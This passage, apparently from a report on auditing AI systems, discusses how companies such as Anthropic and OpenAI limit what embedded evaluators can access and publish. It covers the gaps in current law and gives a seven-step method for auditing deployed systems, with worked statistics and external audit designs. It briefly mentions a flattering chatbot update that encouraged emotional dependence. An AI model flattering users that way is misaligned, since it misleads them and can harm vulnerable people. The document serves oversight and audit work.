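Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors. Giving evaluators confidential access is a reasonable answer, but the public then has to trust the evaluators, and companies still control part of what they can publish. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

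OpenAI's terms are more restrictive in some respects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions, which at least lets readers see where the gaps are.

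Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The critics are right that most people would not call this employee-like access. A tester with doubts about an update might hesitate to share them in a conversation their employer has approved.

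Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. Level 1 audits of all five GPT-4o updates would have cost between $1.5 million and $3 million. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Time is a bigger constraint than money, because an audit of several weeks would delay every update. The expense would be harder for smaller developers to absorb, and a company that pays for audits voluntarily may be at a disadvantage against competitors that do not.

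Like New York's hiring law, the Accenture agreement raises the question of who should pay the auditor. Anthropic funds the work, and Accenture is the biggest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, which does not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from having audited companies pay their auditors. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all gain from more demand for audits, helped write their paper.

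Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more broadly whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. The voluntary programmes are open to this objection because the companies choose the evaluators, negotiate the scope and can decline to renew the agreement.

### What the law requires

American developers have let in embedded evaluators under voluntary promises, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. State law requires less. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, but it does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

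The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

None of these duties applied in April 2025, and most are poorly suited to cases like the flattering update. Brundage and colleagues class emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm as risks that arise from how people and AI systems interact. They found that the two state laws do not cover this category and that the European code covers it only partly. Under the California law, a developer that made the same mistake would probably not have to report it to the state or explain publicly why it had overruled its own testers.

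## How to audit a system where it is used

No auditor can test every use of a chatbot, or even every way in which a caseworker might use the rent-subsidy tool. An audit of a system in use has to start with a narrower question, and with someone who needs the answer. It can follow seven steps:

1. Choose the claim to test and the forum that will receive the result.
2. Map the software, the people and the data that pass between them.
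3. Choose a comparison, including the process that the system replaces.
4. Collect evidence about the software and about the people who use it.
5. Give affected people a say in what to test and what the results mean.
6. Report the findings, the access behind them and whatever remains untested.
7. Check the repair.

### Choosing the claim and the forum

An auditor can test the claim that the subsidy tool flags no more than 10% of correct applications in any group, but can't test the claim that the tool is fair until someone says what fairness requires. It helps to ask the council committee in advance what evidence would persuade it and what it would do if the claim turned out to be false. If nobody on the committee can answer, a court, an ombudsman or a newspaper may be a better audience for the audit.

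Choosing a claim also means leaving other complaints out. Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024), in *Making Algorithms Public*, illustrate this with a coin. A statistician can toss a coin many times to see whether it is biased, and can extend the test to the person who tosses it. No number of tosses will show whether it was right to settle the matter with a coin. Geiger and colleagues then examine four attempts to audit real systems, all of which left people arguing:

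| System | What the auditors examined | What remained in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis software from three companies | Errors in labelling faces as male or female, by skin tone and gender | Whether police should use such software at all |
| COMPAS, which predicts whether defendants will reoffend | Error rates for Black and white defendants in a Florida county, and how the courts used the scores | Which error rate matters, and whether past arrests are a fair guide |
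| Pymetrics, a set of games that screens job applicants | Whether the company's code and checks applied the four-fifths rule correctly | Whether a company should help to fund, define and write its own audit |
| ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that reports gunshots | Police records of what officers found after an alert | How many alerts were false, and whether the system leads to over-policing |

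The Pymetrics auditors compared men with women and racial groups with each other, but not combinations of sex and race. They argued that the relevant US regulators did not recognise such combinations. Such an audit can miss a disparity that affects one combination. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and the games advance 50 white men, 50 white women, 50 Black men and 34 Black women. The selection rate is 42% for women and 50% for men, a ratio of 0.84. The ratio for Black and white applicants is also 0.84, so the games satisfy the four-fifths rule for both sex and race. But the ratio for Black women to each other group is 0.34 / 0.50 = 0.68, well below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

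ShotSpotter's maker offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code, but no data. The organisation declined, partly because the code alone would not have settled the question. The MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group, used police records instead and found that, over 21 months, 86% of police responses to alerts ended with no report of a crime. This is not the rate of false alarms, because someone may have fired a gun even if officers filed no report, a point made in a study that the company commissioned. But it is a good measure of how often officers went to a neighbourhood prepared for gunfire and filed no report of a crime.

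Geiger and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat an audit as part of a continuing public argument instead of a way to end one. This is good advice about scope, but their test of success is generous. They say the ShotSpotter case built public capacity for oversight, partly because the company's refusal to cooperate motivated activists, and few audits could fail by that standard. A narrow finding can also be useful. The companies behind the face-analysis software accepted the auditors' figures, and the differences disappeared within two years.

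### Mapping the system

An auditor can map the subsidy tool by following a few real applications through it, as Ananny and Crawford's idea of looking across a system suggests. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, distinguish three kinds of connection that can fail even when each part works:

- **Between components.** The income register sends the tool a date in the wrong format, and the tool reads it as a missing month of income.
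- **Between the system and its surroundings.** Caseworkers take a score as a verdict, although the vendor meant it as a prompt to look more closely.
- **Between AI systems.** A language model summarises tenants' letters, and the tool scores the summary, including its mistakes.

Davis and colleagues screened more than 4,200 documents and found only 58 on AI audits that treat such connections as central. About two-thirds of these proposed or described a method instead of applying an existing one. Some researchers also claimed more than they had tested. One team said it had audited systems for detecting skin cancer but had measured only the models' accuracy. The search ended in November 2024, so it missed any later work.

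The map is easier to draw if the office already keeps a trail for each decision. The trail would include the register entry the tool read and its date, the software version, the score, the threshold, the caseworker's action and the result of any appeal. Computer scientists call this decision provenance. When a tenant complains that her payment stopped in March, the auditor can see whether the cause was an old register entry, the model or a caseworker who ignored a low score. The trail would also help a forum deal with the problem of many hands. However, a detailed trail puts a lot of personal information in one place, and it is reliable only if staff fill it in honestly.

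#### Auditing from the inside

An organisation's own auditors can start before the system has made any decisions. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) divides an internal audit into five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

During scoping, auditors review the system's purpose, ask who it might harm and look at similar products, but hardly touch the software itself. Raji and colleagues compare two imaginary clients, one wanting a tool to screen for child abuse and the other a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile. The screening tool could separate a family or overlook a child in danger. The photo booth could exclude autistic people or people from cultures with different smiling habits, even though it seems harmless.

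During mapping, the auditors record who is responsible for each part of the product and interview them. They also list the ways the product could fail, so they can test the most serious ones first. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them with the engineers. They then collect the remaining documents, run the tests and compare the results with the principles they began with. Raji and colleagues borrow the idea of a design history file from the medical device industry. It records every stage of a product's development and the changes made to it.

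Internal auditors can get access that outsiders rarely have, and can stop a fault before it hurts anyone. But Raji and colleagues can only hope that a thorough process will persuade engineers to act on the recommendations. An internal audit also does not create a forum outside the company, and auditors cannot observe how customers will use a product before customers have it.

### Choosing a comparison

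To interpret a false positive rate of 10%, the auditor needs something to compare it with. The standard may supply a limit, such as a maximum gap between groups. The auditor should also compare the tool with whatever the office did before, or would do without it. Amsterdam did this by measuring its caseworkers' mistakes, but its live pilot compared the model with caseworkers' results from another period. The subsidy office could avoid that weakness by randomly assigning half the applications to the tool and half to caseworkers, and having each select cases from its own half. If the tool is too risky for that, it can run silently while staff work as usual, as the sepsis model did at Mass General Brigham.

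#### How many people to check

The auditor must decide on the size of the sample before looking at the results. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 10% of correct applications from one group and 15% from another. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which statisticians call 80% power. The auditor also accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

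n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)²

n = 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025 ≈ 680

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The products in the middle measure how much each rate varies by chance.

These 680 must all be people the tool should not flag. If only 40% of a group's applicants have nothing to investigate, as with non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's data, the auditor needs about 1,700 applicants from that group alone, which is more than Amsterdam's whole pilot covered (fewer than 1,600).

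The number of people an audit needs depends even more on the size of the gap. Detecting a gap between 10% and 12.5% would take about 2,500 people in each group, while detecting one as large as the subsidy tool's, between 24% and 5%, would take only about 50. A small audit that finds no gap may therefore have ruled out only a very large one.

The subsidy office receives about 250 correct applications a month from recent movers, so it would need almost three months to collect 680. It normally investigates only flagged files, so the auditor would also have to draw a random sample of unflagged files and have someone check them. The checks should preferably use records the city already holds, so that tenants do not face another investigation.

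### Five ways to collect evidence from outside

An auditor without the office's cooperation usually adapts a test that American researchers developed to detect discrimination in housing and employment. In the 1970s, the US housing department sent actors of different races, with similar incomes and the same script, to ask about the same kinds of homes. To test employers, researchers send them equivalent CVs under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If Emily receives more replies, her qualifications cannot be the reason. Imana and colleagues applied the same logic when they ran paired job ads on Facebook.

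Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues adapted this tradition to online platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), which proposed five designs. The last column of the table is based on their reading of US law at the time.

| Design | What it can establish | Main source of error | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Which rules and inputs the software contains | Behaviour also depends on data and settings | Low if the owner discloses the code, but most owners treat it as a trade secret |
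| User survey | What people report seeing in ordinary use | Faulty memory, and no way to isolate a cause | Low, but answers may be sensitive |
| Scraping (automated requests for pages or results) | What a platform returns to many repeated requests | Requests may not resemble real use, and do not isolate a cause | High: breach of the platform's terms and possibly of computer crime law |
| Sock puppets (programs posing as users) | Whether changing one feature of a user changes the results | Fake users may not behave like people, or may disturb the system | High: as for scraping, plus the use of false data |
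| Crowdsourcing (recruited people carry out set tasks) | What different people or places receive for the same task | Recruits may be unrepresentative or ignore instructions | Lower, because real people use the platform |

**Code audits.** After the SABRE affair, the US Civil Aeronautics Board ruled in 1984 that operators of booking systems must tell anyone who asked which criteria the systems used to rank flights and how much each counted. X has not published the equivalent for its feed. But even published rules can be hard to interpret. Expert programmers publicly disagreed about what one part of Reddit's ranking code did, and investigators had to run data through it to find out.

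People often misreport their own behaviour in surveys. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% for some survey answers when researchers compared them with what people had done. A browser extension that saves each page is more accurate, and it also records what no outsider could otherwise see. Bodo, Helberger and colleagues (2017), in *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis*, point out that newspaper readers could once assume their neighbours had seen the same front page, whereas every user of a personalised service may see something different.

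**Scraping** works best for counting what is publicly available. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested one Netflix web address after another and found 76,897 categories of film. Netflix did not object, perhaps because the story was good publicity.

**Sock puppets** are programs that pose as users. They can pose as people who are poor, gay or HIV-positive, so real people don't have to reveal such things to researchers. The auditor can also control their behavior, making two fake users act identically except in one respect. But a program that watches every video to the end may train a feed in a way that few people would.

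Sandvig and colleagues considered **crowdsourcing** the most promising design, mainly for legal reasons. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it risky to access a website in ways its owner had not authorised, and paying people to use the site was safer than programming a computer to do it. The Supreme Court read the act more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but platforms can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. Other countries have their own rules, so an auditor needs current legal advice before choosing a design.

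Paired tests also raise an ethical problem, because they deceive people and waste their time. Researchers have generally accepted this when the aim is to expose serious discrimination, but they are less forgiving when the aim is trivial. In 2001 a Columbia business professor studying customer service wrote to New York restaurants with a false story about food poisoning, and two dozen owners sued. A test of software usually wastes less time, but false applications to the subsidy office could delay payments to real tenants.

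### Testing people as well as software

All five designs can show what a system does to its users, but they are less good at showing how users change in response. *Sociotechnical Audits* (Lam, Pandit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method for studying both. The auditor first observes what an algorithm shows people, then changes what they see and measures their reactions.

#### Swapping people's ads

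Lam and colleagues audited targeted advertising where it is used. The industry collects large amounts of personal data on the assumption that people respond better to ads chosen for them. To test that assumption, the researchers built a browser extension that could record and replace ads without help from any advertising company.

They recruited American adults online. Of the 402 people who installed the extension, 244 completed the two-week study. In the first week, participants saw their normal ads. The researchers had paired them at random, and in the second week each participant saw ads that advertisers had aimed at the other member of the pair. This kept the ads realistic while breaking the link between ad and person. Participants rated the ads after each week on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral:

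| Average rating | Own ads, week 1 | Partner's ads, week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the ads | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling that the ads represent them | 4.10 | 2.77 |

Targeting made a clear difference, although people were lukewarm even about ads meant for them. Lam and colleagues also asked participants about individual ads after each week. Interest in the partner's ads was about 17% higher after a week of seeing them, while interest in participants' own ads fell by 1.6%. The researchers infer that targeted ads may succeed partly because they are familiar, which would weaken the case for collecting so much data.

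The evidence for this second finding is weaker. When the researchers analysed all the ads together, they found no significant change in interest between the two weeks, and the rise appeared only in follow-up comparisons. No group kept its normal ads throughout, so ratings might have changed for other reasons. Participants also still saw their usual ads on their phones, and a week is a short time to measure a change in taste.

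The method is still useful where a company offers no switch like the one between X's two feeds. It suits systems whose output appears in a browser and whose effects are mild enough to experiment with ethically. This rules out, for example, swapping two defendants' risk scores to see what a judge would do.

#### Watching staff follow or override a score

For those systems, the auditor can study decisions that staff have already made. Suppose the subsidy tool gives 40 recent movers and 40 other tenants scores between 70 and 75. Caseworkers then withhold payments from 24 of the recent movers (60%) and 12 of the other tenants (30%). The software scored all 80 people almost the same, so the difference must come from what happened afterwards. The caseworkers may be biased, or they may have noticed something in the files that the tool does not use. The auditor needs to read the files and talk to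 the caseworkers to find out which.

Existing audits have begun to examine how people use an algorithm's output. Davis and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers compared social workers' assessments of risk with those of a child protection algorithm, and examined whether the social workers then changed their minds. According to Geiger and colleagues, journalists showed that judges interpreted COMPAS scores selectively. An auditor can also ask staff to assess old files, with the score shown on a random selection of them and hidden on the rest. If their assessments nearly always match the score when they can see it but often differ from it when they can't, their review adds little protection.

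#### A scorecard for police facial recognition

Some audits mainly examine the people and rules around a system. In *A Sociotechnical Audit*, Radiya-Dixit (2022) used the law, existing research and advice from academics, government, campaigners and police organisations to draw up a scorecard for police use of facial recognition in England and Wales. The scorecard's questions cover privacy and legality, discrimination, accountability, and oversight by independent experts and the public.

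Radiya-Dixit applied it to three police trials. Two used live cameras, in London and South Wales, and the third used a mobile phone app in South Wales. All three failed to meet minimum ethical and legal standards. For example, London's Metropolitan Police published no evaluation of racial or gender bias before its trials and no figures on the race or sex of the people it arrested as a result. The ethics body for the South Wales trials had no independent experts in human rights or data protection, judging by its available minutes.

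A scorecard like this needs no access to the software, so a campaign group or journalist can use it. It also counts missing information as a failing instead of a reason to stop the audit. This is fair where the police have a duty to be open, but a poor result may reflect what they did not publish as much as how they used the technology. Radiya-Dixit adds that a good result would not justify using the technology, because the scorecard tests only for minimum standards.

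### Giving affected people a say

Affected people can point to harms that an auditor would not think to measure. When Twitter users noticed that the platform's image-cropping tool tended to cut out Black faces, the company held a public competition to find other faults. Participants discovered similar problems with pictures of elderly and disabled people, and with images containing Arabic script.

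Tenants might tell the subsidy auditor that they care less about being flagged than about how long their payments stop. The auditor would then measure days without payment as well as false positives, and might find that two groups with equal error rates go without payment for very different lengths of time.

The auditor has to involve tenants before deciding which claim to test and what sample to use. People who first hear of an audit when it is finished can only comment on questions that others chose. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) recall in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that early housing and job tests often involved collaboration between researchers and communities, and that social scientists later moved away from this. The auditor can pay tenants for their time and publish a reply to each of their recommendations. Having a say in the audit doesn't replace a forum that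 can act on it. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, was consulted early but had no power to stop the project.

### Reporting the result

The report should state which version of the system the auditor tested, with what access, who paid and what the auditor left out. It should also give figures that readers will not misunderstand. Police forces often quote a false positive rate for facial recognition, and Radiya-Dixit shows how flattering this can be. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, of which seven are wrong:

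false positive rate: 7 / 10,000 = 0.07%

share of matches that are correct: 3 / 10 = 30%

The first figure is low mainly because almost nobody in a crowd is on the police's list. The second matters more to someone an officer has just stopped.

Officers can improve on the software by rejecting bad matches. If they dismiss four of the seven wrong matches on sight and stop the other six people, three of the six stops are correct, or 50%. Publishing that figure alongside the software's 30% would show how much the officers' check helps. Neither figure measures how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. To measure that, the police have to add volunteers to the list and send them through the crowd.

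The audit report should also include the system's settings. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) quotes the Metropolitan Police as saying that its software has settings at which differences between demographic groups are not statistically significant. An auditor would need to know whether officers used those settings during the deployment being audited, and whether the test included enough people to detect a difference.

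### Checking the repair

An organisation that promises to fix a fault may improve only the figure the auditor published. The auditor should therefore repeat the original test with new cases and check whether the fix caused harm elsewhere. Amsterdam's reweighting, for example, closed one gap between groups but widened others. The original auditors of face-analysis software, with several colleagues, retested the same products two years later and found no significant differences by gender or skin colour. They still called such a test a low bar, because accurate software can be used for harmful surveillance.

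Systems also change for reasons unrelated to an audit. The vendor updates the model, the office moves the threshold, or tenants learn which answers attract attention. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, lists short-lived results and low reproducibility among the weaknesses of current audits. Users can also lose access to a system entirely. Davis and colleagues recount that Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts that depended on it.

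Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse after any material change. If an audit follows this rule, its report should list the changes that count. For the subsidy tool, these could include a new model, a new threshold, a new source of income data or a change in what caseworkers may do with a score. Between audits, the office can track the monthly share of applications flagged in each group. A sudden rise would justify checking the tool again, though it would not prove that the tool had become worse.

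### Cost and privacy

Lam and colleagues paid participants $10 for each of three stages and paid 25 cents to each of the 5,600 people who answered a screening questionnaire. These payments came to about $11,000, not counting the researchers' time or the software they had to build. Similar projects may have to rebuild their tools whenever a browser or platform changes.

Companies can make these audits easier or harder. Imana and colleagues recommend that advertising platforms give public-interest auditors more data and functions than ordinary advertisers get. They also discuss cooperative audits, where the company gives auditors special access under rules that protect their independence. The Pymetrics case shows why those rules matter. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research organisation, wants policymakers to support academic and civil-society auditors, and to let online-safety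 regulators penalise platforms that actively disrupt the auditors' work.

An audit can also invade the privacy of the people it is meant to protect. To compare error rates by race, someone has to record or estimate each person's race. A browser extension may capture medical searches or bank pages. Bodo and colleagues built their monitoring tool, Robin, around a list of approved websites, with a form for justifying additions. Lam and colleagues let participants delete ads from their records, and about a quarter did so. These deletions protect people but may remove the sensitive cases that an auditor most wants to see. For government records, the auditor can write the tests and let the agency run them, as Lighthouse Reports did in Amsterdam, but must then trust the agency's totals.

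### What an audit cannot measure

Some harms do not appear in the system's records. A tenant who is entitled to a subsidy but fears an investigation may never apply, so no error rate will include her. Interviews could establish that such people exist, but it would be hard to count them or to separate their fear of the tool from their fear of the office. Similarly, when South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest, an auditor could have counted the wrong matches but not the people who stayed at home because of the cameras.

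Other objections concern what information a system should use. The COMPAS questionnaire can include questions about defendants' childhoods and how many of their friends have been arrested. Even if the answers predicted crime perfectly, people could reasonably think it wrong to keep someone in jail because of their answers. An auditor can report that the system uses such questions and how much they affect the score, but judges and legislators have to decide whether a court may ask them.
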